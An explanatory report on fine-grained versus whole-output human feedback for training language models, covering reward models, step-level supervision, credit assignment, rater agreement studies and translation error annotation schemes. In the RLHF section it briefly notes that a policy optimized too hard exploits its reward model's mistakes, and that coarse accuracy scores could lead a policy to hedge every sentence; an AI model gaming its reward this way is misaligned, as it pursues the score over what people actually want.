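# Fine-grained and segment-level feedback on long outputs and trajectories

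## What is fine-grained feedback?

Fine-grained feedback is a person's judgement of one part of an AI system's output, one named quality of that output, or both at once. For example, a reader might mark one sentence in a chatbot's answer as false, or a mathematician might check a machine-written solution line by line. Holistic feedback, by contrast, is a single score or preference for the whole output. Developers use both kinds to train language models, which write text, and agents, which act step by step to play a game, use a web browser or control a robot.

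Human feedback is usually holistic. Preferences between pairs of outputs are so common that people often treat learning from human feedback and learning from preferences as the same thing, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. A two-line answer contains few choices to judge, but a single verdict on a ten-page report or an agent's hundred actions lumps many good and bad choices together.

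### How human judgements train a model

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In a video game, the reward can come from the game's score. A helpful answer or a graceful backflip has no such score, so engineers derive the reward from people's opinions. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

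The model being trained is called the policy. It takes in the situation so far and gives a probability to each possible next action. For a language model, an action is writing one more token (a word or piece of a word), and the situation is the prompt plus everything the model has already written. The full sequence of situations and actions is called a trajectory, which for a language model is the text.

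Training begins with the policy producing outputs, usually several for each prompt. People judge them, most often by picking the better of two. A second model, the reward model, trains on those choices until it can score outputs that nobody has read. It is commonly a language model with a small final layer added to output a single number. The policy then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the scores. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized too strongly for its scores ends up exploiting its mistakes.

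The reward model is meant to save human time, because grading every move of a system that needs thousands of hours of practice would take a person far too long. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots while people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT largely followed, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

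### Turning preferences into scores

A preference is not a number, so something has to connect the two. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests. It gives every output a hidden score $r$ and makes the chance that a judge prefers output A to output B depend on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

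If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and a difference of 0 gives even odds. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between scores, so a reward of 2 means nothing on its own. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win.

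The reward model is trained to predict people's choices. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A. If the person picks B, it is 1.31, and the next adjustment lowers A's score relative to B's. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best predict people's choices.

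A and B in the formula can also be parts of outputs. Christiano and colleagues applied it to short pieces of behaviour. Their reward model gives each moment a number, and the sum over the piece replaces $r$. If three moments score 0.2, 0.9 and −0.1, the total is 1, and against a piece that totals 0 the model again predicts 73%. Scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 would give the same prediction, so the person's choice is evidence about the total but not about how it is divided among the moments.

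### Parts and aspects

The field uses its terms loosely, so this report defines four. A segment is any continuous part of an output or trajectory that someone judges on its own. A span is a segment of text whose start and end the annotator chooses; it may be three words or a paragraph. A step is one unit of a written chain of reasoning, usually a line, and the layout sets its boundaries beforehand. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained its model to start each step of a mathematical solution on a new line so that people could label the lines one at a time. A clip is a short segment of an agent's behaviour that a rater watches as video. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds.

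An aspect is a quality that the rater judges separately, such as factual accuracy, relevance or completeness. Feedback can therefore become finer in two independent ways. It can cover a smaller part of the output, such as a sentence or a word, or it can judge a more specific quality, such as accuracy or relevance instead of overall goodness. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on both, calling them density and category. Metz and colleagues, who surveyed 141 papers, similarly distinguish how long a stretch the feedback covers from whether it concerns a particular piece of behaviour or a feature that could appear anywhere. For example, an owner who tells a household robot that it handled the duster badly is commenting on one action, while a preference for blue pillows over green ones concerns a feature.

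| | Overall quality | One named aspect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole output | A preference between two answers, or a score out of ten | A completeness score for an answer |
| Part of it | A preference between two clips, or a good/bad label on a step | A span marked as false |

In practice, projects mix these kinds of feedback. Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark spans of irrelevant or false text, but to judge missing information for the answer as a whole. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked what they liked and disliked, and chose from 20 reasons for liking and 19 for disliking.

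### One answer under four kinds of feedback

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the Moon has phases, how long a full cycle takes, and why there isn't an eclipse every month. The policy writes six sentences:

1. The Moon gives off no light of its own and shines by reflecting sunlight.
2. The Sun always lights the half of the Moon that faces it.
3. As the Moon moves around the Earth, we see more or less of that lit half.
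4. At full moon we see all of it, and at new moon we see none.
5. The cycle from one new moon to the next takes about 35 days.
6. The full moon comes halfway through the cycle, and Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon in 1969.

Sentence 5 is false, since the cycle takes about 29.5 days. The second half of sentence 6 is true but irrelevant. The answer also omits eclipses, which don't happen every month because the Moon's orbit is tilted about five degrees relative to the Earth's.

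A rater first compares this answer with a rival that has the 29.5 days right and explains eclipses, but attributes the phases to the Earth's shadow. The rater prefers the six-sentence answer because the rival gets the main point wrong. The reward model is trained only on which answer won, not on the reason, so the judgement counts in favour of everything in the winner, including the wrong figure of 35 days, and against everything in the loser, including the correct 29.5. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that one of two responses is rarely better in every respect, so cases like this are common. Other comparisons can correct the problem if enough of them pair a right number with a wrong one in answers that are otherwise about equal.

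Next the rater gives the answer an overall score, say 6 out of 10. This doesn't require a second answer for comparison, and it places the answer on a scale, unlike a win over one other answer. But an answer with no factual errors and a rambling style could also get a 6. The score shows that something fell short, but not whether the learner should fix the facts, cut the digressions or write more.

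Scoring each aspect separately distinguishes those cases. The rater might give 4 out of 5 for relevance, 3 for accuracy and 2 for completeness. The missing eclipses now count as an omission, and the learner can identify the kind of each fault but not its location. An accuracy score of 3 could result from an error in any of the six sentences, and a policy could respond by hedging all of them.

Finally, the rater marks spans, labeling "about 35 days" as false and the clause about Armstrong as irrelevant. These marks show where each of the two faults is and what kind it is. Sentences 1 to 4 stay unmarked, which the learner may treat as mild approval, though the rater may just have skimmed them. CH-Wang and colleagues did not ask annotators to mark every good and bad point, so unmarked text in their data may still contain either.

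The omission of eclipses is harder to mark, because missing text has no start or end to underline. Wu and colleagues had annotators judge completeness on the whole answer and also mark the sentences in the source passages that the answer should have used. Marked spans also don't show how serious each error is or how good the answer is overall. An answer with two marks in six sentences could be excellent or useless. The mark on "about 35 days" doesn't supply the right number either, so Wu and colleagues also asked for a corrected rewrite.

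### Checking the result or checking the steps

For chains of reasoning, training on labels for only the final result is called outcome supervision, and training on labels for the individual steps is called process supervision. A reward model that scores each step is called a process reward model (PRM).

In one problem that Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. If the numerator is $x$, then $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$, so $5x = 2(3x-7)$, so $5x = 6x - 14$, and $x = 14$. Suppose a model makes a mistake while multiplying out, writes $5x = 6x - 7$, and ends with $x = 7$. Outcome supervision gives the whole solution one label, "wrong", which a program can assign by comparing 7 with 14. Process supervision labels individual steps, with a positive label for each line before the mistake and a negative label for the line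 that contains it. In most of the data collection, the labellers stopped at the first mistake. They could also label a step neutral if it was ambiguous, for instance valid but a poor idea.

Stopping at the first mistake makes the two methods easier to compare. For a correct solution, both indicate that every step is correct. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, but process supervision also shows where it is. The methods also differ when a solution contains two errors that cancel out, because it still arrives at 14 and a check of the final answer approves it.

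Outcome supervision has the advantage of taking few resources when a program can do the checking. Lambert describes reinforcement learning on such checkable tasks as the newest major stage in training language models, with RLHF now one stage among several. So a good deal of current training scores each output only once, at the end, without human judgement.

### The credit assignment problem

Credit assignment means working out which parts of an output or trajectory earned its reward. The problem arises whenever feedback covers only the whole. In the usual setup, as Wu and colleagues describe it, the reward for a text arrives at its last token and every earlier token gets zero, so the algorithm has to distribute credit to the earlier tokens. Some widely used algorithms give every token in an output the same credit, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment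 in language models. Under that rule, a poor score for the Moon answer counts against "reflecting sunlight" as much as against "about 35 days".

Training on a single score for each answer works better than it sounds, because the policy writes many answers. Some contain the wrong number and some the right one. If everything else varies more or less at random, the wrong number turns up more often among the low-scoring answers, and the undeserved penalties on good sentences tend to cancel out over enough attempts. Outputs with more parts require more attempts for this to happen.

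Outputs have grown much longer. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote about 23,000 tokens per problem on a 2025 mathematics competition. Agents commonly take between ten and a hundred turns, each consisting of an action and a response from the environment. In one software-engineering setup, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) splits the agent's problem into deciding how much credit each action deserves and dividing that credit among the action's tokens.

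A single label for a whole output doesn't show where the error is, which makes learning harder for both the reward model and the policy. Lightman and colleagues argue that this is worst for the reward model on hard problems, where most solutions contain an error somewhere and the label adds little information. If 95 of 100 solutions fail, "wrong" carries about 0.07 bits of information, while identifying the first bad line among ten equally suspect ones carries about 3.3 bits. When the policy is trained with reinforcement learning, step labels or marked spans help directly only if each part also gets its own reward. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores into one number to rank whole solutions. A policy trained on that number would still get only one reward per solution.

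The place a rater marks as wrong may also not be the place that decided the result. An agent may open the wrong file at turn 3, notice, and finish the task just as well. Another may take a sensible-looking action at turn 5 that ruins everything after it. Zhang warns against treating how plausible a step looks, how well it predicts success and how much it contributed to success as a single quantity called credit. The distinction between fault and cause hardly matters for the Moon answer, because a false sentence is a fault in itself. But a rater who labels an agent's individual actions is partly guessing at what they will lead to.

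## How reliable are judgements of a whole long output?

Training on preferences assumes that people can tell which of two outputs is better. To compare two long reports, a rater has to read thousands of words, check claims in a field they may not know, and decide whether, say, a wrong date matters more than a missing topic.

The verdict can go wrong through noise or bias. Noise means that another rater, or the same rater on another day, would have chosen differently. Bias means that most raters lean the same way for a bad reason, such as one report sounding more confident. Collecting more judgements averages out noise but doesn't remove bias.

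### How often experts agree on long reports

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied "deep research" systems, which search for sources and write a long, cited answer to a question. They hired five experts, four of them with PhDs, to rank reports on computer science questions. The experts ranked reports in sets of three, with ties allowed. The reports in a set answered the same question but came from different systems, and each set took an expert 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts ranked every set, and they agreed on 55.0% of the 600 pairs of reports within the sets. Each pair has three possible labels (first better, second better, tie), so random choices would agree about a third of the time.

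Many of the disagreements were mild, with one expert seeing a tie where the other saw a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises from 55.0% to 82.9% if such cases get half credit, but half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%. The 82.9% figure is consistent with full credit, in which case the experts picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

Agreement also depended on how different the systems were. It was 73.1% when comparing the best and worst of the six systems, but 55.3% when comparing the top two. This matters for training because RLHF usually compares several outputs from one policy, which are likely to be closer in quality than reports from rival products. Other recent studies found more agreement, such as 68.4% for DeepResearch Bench and 84% for ResearchQA, but they compared fewer systems and may have counted ties differently.

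### Different raters value different things

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues asked specialists in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare answers to questions from Reddit. Each pair contained either two human answers or one human answer and one from GPT-3. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on a pair and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. Across 260 judgements, experts who saw the same pair chose the same answer about 80% of the time. After correction for chance, agreement was only fair in economics but substantial in history.

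The explanations show how reasonable people can differ. One question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. One answer gave two causes, hormones and exposure to the sun. The other said the matter was unsettled and explained a single theory. The expert chose the answer with two causes, and noted that both answers left out genetics. A rater who values candour about uncertainty could easily have picked the other one.

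Knowledge of the subject also changes what people notice. Another expert caught an answer that wrongly said blood thinners break down clots. Xu and colleagues compared 50 expert explanations with 50 by crowdworkers who had judged answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering model. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers relied more often on conciseness and specific detail, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject. The two groups saw different questions, which may account for some of the difference.

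Even experts in the same field weigh the qualities of an output differently. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, no single quality predicted everyone's choices. One expert's rankings mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another cared more about whether the citations supported the claims.

### Confidence and length

Crowdworkers often work fast. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid workers £0.30 to score a pair of chatbot responses and £0.60 to check a pair for errors. The median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies less than a minute and a half to score a pair and less than three minutes to check one, although the instructions were to look facts up.

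In their main experiment, the researchers gave language models a hidden instruction to answer prompts either cautiously, as if they didn't know the topic, or with authority, as if they did. Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

| Tone of response | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
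|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers checked 300 responses across five styles, about 60 per style. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is therefore only two or three responses and could be due to chance, but the gap between crowdworkers and researchers is much larger.

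Tone affected these crowdworkers' judgements even though they were looking specifically for factual errors. Their general impression of a response also affected their answers. When Hosking and colleagues included responses to the wrong prompt, which were irrelevant but no less true than the others, crowdworkers marked them as less factual.

A separate group scored responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would penalize refusals more than false claims. Scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

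Length has a less clear effect. Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred longer responses until they became repetitive. In the data from Xu and colleagues, always picking the longer answer matched the experts' choice 68% of the time, about as often as a version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences (69%), though longer answers may really be more complete. The same rule matched only 52% to 57% of crowdworkers' choices about WebGPT, so length can be a useful clue to quality in one set of answers and nearly useless in another.

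### Rating a summary clause by clause

Smaller parts of a text might be easier to judge than the whole. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 120 summaries, averaging a little over 200 words each, of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. Raters judged faithfulness, meaning whether the source text supports the claims in the summary. Of 44 earlier papers in which people evaluated long summaries, 37 used judgements of the whole summary and only 6 used anything finer.

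Krishna and colleagues compared the two methods on the same summaries, with three raters for each. In one, raters scored the whole summary. In the other, they marked each clause as supported or unsupported, and the score was the percentage supported. For example, if one rater rejects 3 of 20 clauses and another rejects 4, their scores are 85 and 80.

Rating by clause made the scores more consistent. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the biomedical papers. It fell less, from 11.7 to 9.3, for biomedical summaries from models that could not copy long phrases from the source.

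Part of this improvement comes from averaging. One careless judgement among 20 clauses moves the score by only five points, while a careless overall rating has no other judgements to offset it. The two methods also used different scales and, for the stories, different raters. Every clause counts equally, so getting a minor character's job wrong lowers the score as much as getting the ending wrong.

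Both methods still ranked the summarization systems in the same order on average, so a researcher could make up for the extra noise in whole-summary ratings by collecting more of them. When Krishna and colleagues had raters judge only a random half of the clauses, the summaries ranked much as they did with full ratings (correlations of 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between raters grew by 30% to 40%. Raters still needed to read the whole source. Highlighting the passages most likely to support a clause made them neither more accurate nor faster overall.

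### What reward models learn from whole-output judgements

Disagreement between raters limits how well any reward model can predict their choices. Suppose each rater has a probability $p$ of picking the more popular of two answers. Two raters then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If two people agree 80% of the time, as in the study by Xu and colleagues, the probability $p$ that one of them chooses the more popular answer is about 0.89. A model can therefore predict an individual's choice at most 89% of the time, by always picking the more popular answer. With 60% agreement, the maximum is 72%.

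The reward model that Wu and colleagues trained on overall preferences fell well short of such ceilings. It predicted held-out choices with 57.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Their reward model for completeness reached 70.9%. The answers were only around 100 words long, so this did not test very long text. Wu and colleagues say the result supports their view that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than a specific fault.

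The comparison is uneven, however, because people chose the preferred answers while a program chose the more complete ones. The program compared the source sentences each answer drew on with those behind an annotator's corrected answer. It applied a fixed rule consistently, so its choices should be easier to predict than people's. The 57.2% shows that overall preferences were hard to learn from about 15,000 pairs, but the 14-point gap doesn't show how much of that difficulty came from judging answers as a whole.

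*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models on responses averaging about 3,000 tokens. In most of the test, the model picks the best of four responses, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time, but for mathematical reasoning it chooses between two. The best model scored 74.9%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models handle long text worse than short text. Their results only weakly support this, because the same model also scored 74.9% on RewardBench 2, a test with shorter responses, and several others did about equally well on both. Outside mathematical reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which responses counted as correct, so those scores measure agreement with the two models rather than with people.

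Another of their experiments doesn't depend on this answer key. They made two copies of a response, put a false statement in one and a similar true statement at the same place in the other, and checked which copy the reward model preferred. The responses ran from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o made more mistakes as the responses got longer, and did worst when the false statement was in the middle. A reward model from Skywork, which outputs a single score, performed equally well at all lengths but was better at catching errors near the end. The experiment covered only these two models.

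### When disagreement is not a mistake

Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that someone judged badly. Xu and colleagues say that when two experts disagree, both have still evaluated the answers properly. Hwang and colleagues likewise attribute much of the disagreement they found to different ideas of what makes a good report.

Expertise doesn't seem to make disagreements go away, which suggests that they don't come mainly from ignorance. Hwang and colleagues had experts revisit cases where they and a language model disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. On questions near their own field, the experts often accepted the model's judgement. On questions they had written about topics they knew intimately, they more often called the difference subjective. However, these were disagreements with a model and not with another expert.

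A reward model with a single score can't represent such differences. If half the raters prefer a short answer and half a complete one, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both answers the same score, though no rater thinks they are equally good. Separate scores for brevity and completeness would represent the two preferences separately.

People are much more consistent when the question is precise. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, had a language model write five versions of a text, leaving out more of the user's requirements each time. People then ranked the versions by how well they met the full list, and reproduced the complete intended order, one of 120 possible, 79.4% of the time. Two general-purpose reward models did so 32.9% and 45.3% of the time. But this is a narrower question than which text is best, since a text can meet every requirement and still be dull.

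Overall judgements can also reflect qualities that a list of criteria leaves out. In the explanations that Xu and colleagues collected, the most common deciding factor for both experts and crowdworkers was how easy the answer was to understand, which earlier evaluations of long answers had never measured. Organization and flow also influenced the experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues. These are qualities of the report as a whole, and they were not among the four that the benchmark scored. A rater who could only mark false, irrelevant or missing material could not have recorded any of these qualities.

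## How do translators mark and score errors?

Machine translation has the longest tradition of marking errors in text, and its researchers have tried overall scores, lists of errors and combinations of the two. Much of this work happens at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where dozens of systems translate the same documents. People judge each translation one segment at a time, usually a sentence or a paragraph, and a system's score is the average over its segments. Since the goal is to rank systems, any marks in the text have to be converted into a number.

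### Direct assessment

In direct assessment, a rater reads a translation and gives it a score from 0 to 100. WMT adopted this method in 2017, after years of asking raters to rank translations. It is quick and needs little training, but raters use the scale differently. WMT therefore also calculated a standardized score, which is the number of standard deviations a rating lies above or below that rater's average. A 90 from a generous rater with an average of 85 and a standard deviation of 5 counts the same as an 80 from a strict rater with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20.

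Standardizing the scores can change the ranking a great deal when systems are close. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) lists the 2020 WMT scores for nine translations from Chinese into English. The raw averages all fell between 74.8 and 78.0. DeepMind's system had the highest but came sixth after standardization.

### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) replaces the overall score with a list of errors. It began as a catalogue of error types from which each user picks the relevant ones, and was developed in EU research projects between 2012 and 2018. Freitag and colleagues argue that raters already have to notice errors to score any translation, so they should write them down.

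In one scheme, a professional translator compares the translation with the source text and highlights each error as narrowly as possible. Two mistranslated words in a sentence count as two errors. The translator gives each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, a subcategory, such as omission or grammar, and a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, while a minor error is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning. A neutral mark records a personal preference.

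Translators mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the worst ones, to limit the effect of long segments. If a segment is too garbled for them to separate the errors, they mark all of it as "non-translation". The severity weights then turn the marks into points:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
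| Neutral mark | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of its points, averaged over the raters. It runs from 0 (no errors) to 25, so lower is better. Minor punctuation errors add little to the score because they don't affect the meaning and software can easily fix them. A missing comma that changes the meaning is a major error and adds 5 points.

The general MQM standard recommends 10 points for a major error and 100 for a critical one. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because what is critical depends on how people will use the text. They tried major weights from 1 to 10 and checked how stable the ranking of systems stayed when they resampled the data. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart, rather than deriving the weight from how much an error harms readers.

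Omissions are easier to mark in translation than in a chatbot's answer, because the translator can highlight the source words that the translation left out. The explanation of eclipses missing from the Moon answer had no corresponding source text to highlight.

### Error Span Annotation

Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines error marks with an overall score. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues designed it to be cheaper than MQM and more reliable than direct assessment (*Error Span Annotation*, 2024). The rater highlights errors and labels each one minor or major, without choosing a category. To mark an omission, the rater highlights a "missing" tag placed after the translation. The rater then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100 while looking at the marks. Labels on the scale define 33 as preserving some of the meaning, 66 as preserving most of it, and 100 as perfect.

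This final score determines the ranking, and the marks mainly serve to make raters look closely before they score. The training exercises that raters complete beforehand show that the score can reflect differences in quality that the marks miss. In one exercise, the German source sentence says that the dog ran outside. "The dog walked outside" has a minor error and should get about 80. "The dog stayed inside" has a major error and should get 20. A version that leaves out the dog also has a major error but should get only 5. MQM would give both major errors the same 5-point penalty. In another exercise, the rater should mark nothing in a stiff but correct sentence and still give it only about 70.

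An overall score also avoids penalizing a text just for being longer, which adding up points can do. If a text with two major errors is repeated, its quality stays the same, but its penalty rises from 10 to 20. This matters more now that WMT evaluates whole paragraphs.

### One passage under the three protocols

Suppose a museum's German website says that it is closed on Mondays, and that children under twelve have free entry but need an adult with them. Two systems translate the notice:

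- **A:** The museum is closed on Tuesdays. Children under twelve have free entry, but must be accompanied by an adult.
- **B:** The museum is closed at Mondays. Children under twelve years have free entry, but must be accompanied from an adult .

Treat the notice as one segment. A rater using direct assessment might be impressed by how well A reads. Kocmi and colleagues mention earlier evidence that direct assessment favours fluency over accuracy. The same rater might lower A's score under ESA, after highlighting "Tuesdays" as a major error. Plausible results are:

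| | Translation A | Translation B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment (higher is better) | 80 | 65 |
| MQM marks | "Tuesdays": mistranslation, major (5) | "at": grammar, minor (1); "twelve years": awkward style, minor (1); "from": grammar, minor (1); space before the full stop: punctuation, minor (0.1) |
| MQM score (lower is better) | 5 | 3.1 |
| ESA marks | One major | Four minor |
| ESA score (higher is better) | 45 | 75 |

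B wins under MQM because a major error counts for 5 points. A would win if a major error counted for less than B's total of 3.1 points, and the range of weights that Freitag and colleagues tried includes 2. The weight sets how many minor errors are as bad as one major error, and the right number depends on the reader. A family that relies on A may arrive on a Monday and find the doors locked, but a publisher might consider B unfit to print. MQM keeps the full list of errors, so a researcher can change the weights later without hiring the raters again.

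In ESA, each rater both marks errors and gives an overall score, which allows a separate check on the weight given to major errors. Kocmi and colleagues looked for the weight that made a score calculated from the marks correlate best with the raters' overall scores. The best weight was 4.8, close to the 5 that Freitag and colleagues had chosen for another reason.

The exact weight given to errors often makes little difference to how whole systems rank. In the data from Freitag and colleagues, counting only major errors gave almost the same ranking as the full score, though counting only minor errors could give a very different one. For Chinese to English, all ten translations scored between 0.74 and 0.82 on minor errors, and one of the two human translations came last.

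### How experts reordered the crowd's ranking

Freitag and colleagues rated the 2020 WMT translations again to see whether the original rankings held up. They covered English to German and Chinese to English, with ten translations of each text, including human ones. For each language pair, six professional translators did the MQM annotation, with three of them rating each segment. A separate group of six professionals gave the same segments overall scores from 0 to 6, and so did crowd workers. The ranks for Chinese to English were:

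| Translation | WMT crowd, 0–100 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| WeChat AI | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Tencent | 4 | 6 | 5 (tie) | 5 |
| OPPO | 7 | 4 | 5 (tie) | 6 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

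WMT's crowd workers had ranked the human translation last of nine. The professionals ranked both human translations ahead of every machine system, with MQM scores of 3.43 and 3.62 against 5.03 for the best machine system (lower is better). DiDi's system fell from second in the crowd's ranking to ninth in the professionals'.

The WMT crowd workers compared each translation with a human reference translation and did not see the Chinese source, which may explain part of the difference. They also gave less than one usable rating per segment on average. But the two groups using the 0–6 scale both saw the source and still ranked the translations very differently.

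The table suggests that expertise mattered more than marking errors. Professionals giving a single score ranked the systems in the same order as professionals using MQM, apart from one tie. Freitag and colleagues conclude that single scores seem good enough for a competition like WMT, but that MQM is better at separating close systems. They point out that Tencent and DiDi were only 0.04 apart on the 0–6 scale and further apart under MQM. However, MQM's advantage is small once the scales' different ranges are taken into account. The gap was about 9% of the distance between the best and worst translations on the 0–6 scale and about 12% under MQM.

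The order also changed for English to German, where the original WMT raters were researchers and translators. The professionals ranked all three human translations above every machine translation, with MQM scores of 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 against 2.02 for the best machine. WMT had ranked the human translation that scored 1.41 last of ten. Its writers had deliberately reworded an existing translation as much as possible. Freitag and colleagues think less expert raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. A rater using MQM has to point to an error, which makes it harder to penalize a translation just for being freely worded.

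### How ESA compares with MQM

Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English-to-German translations from WMT 2023, made by twelve systems and one human. They ran ESA twice, once with eight bilingual annotators and once with ten translators, and also ran MQM with ten professionals experienced in it. They compared the results with WMT's own earlier MQM annotation. ESA and the new MQM run each put 74 of the 78 pairs of systems (94.9%) in the same order as the earlier annotation, while direct assessment did clearly worse.

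ESA was also faster. Annotators took a median of 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 seconds for MQM. ESA cost less per hour too, because the MQM professionals were paid twice as much.

The marks were less reliable than the scores. To check that annotators were paying attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. Under ESA, annotators gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time, but marked the random words as an error only 56% of the time. MQM annotators marked them 76% of the time. Scores calculated from the ESA marks alone also matched the WMT standard less well than the annotators' own scores did. Missing marks do little harm to system rankings, because the overall score makes up for them. They would matter more to someone who wanted to train a model on the marks.

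Both groups in this experiment also seem to have worked quickly. Annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment in the new MQM run and 0.45 and 1.00 in the ESA runs, while WMT's earlier MQM annotators had marked 3.37 in the same translations. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the groups of annotators. The comparison therefore shows that ESA was about as good as a hasty form of MQM and took less time.

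### What WMT uses now

WMT switched to ESA for its main human evaluation in 2024. In 2025, professional annotators used ESA for every human-evaluated language pair except English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, which used MQM (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). ESA suits a competition with many languages because it doesn't require MQM specialists, who are scarce for some languages. Human evaluation was still necessary because automatic scores could mislead. For example, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores for all but one language pair, but people rated it well below the best systems.

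WMT (2026) moved to contrastive ESA, which shows the rater several translations of the same document side by side. The rater still marks errors and scores each translation, now in steps of 5 points with more detailed descriptions of each range. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) designed the method to reduce cost and noise. Raters read the source once for several translations, and they can see what a better version would look like.

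Zouhar and colleagues tested the method on English-to-Japanese translations by nine systems and one human. Showing three translations together cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average difference between two raters' scores fell from 20 points to 17. Appearing beside a strong translation lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average, which is small compared with most differences between systems.

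Raters marked 1.9 errors per segment when they saw one translation at a time and 1.5 when they saw three. These counts don't support another argument for the method, that an error in one translation should help raters notice the same error in another. The scores were more consistent when raters saw three, but some of the time saved may have come from marking fewer errors.

### When few errors remain

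The best translations now contain so few obvious errors that ranking them has become difficult. Under MQM, two translations with no marked errors tie, even if one reads better. In the WMT 2023 data, MQM annotators found no errors in 30.8% of segments, while only 5.2% got a perfect 100 under direct assessment. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, still use the 5, 1 and 0.1 weights as the standard formula. They note that the ranking of closely matched systems increasingly depends on minor errors, although raters agree less on these than on major ones.

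One response is to choose harder texts. For 2025, the WMT organizers used a model that predicts translation difficulty from the source text alone, and kept the most difficult news articles, social media posts and video transcripts. Even so, human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. In the English-to-Japanese test of contrastive ESA, the human translation ranked fifth of ten when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three at once.

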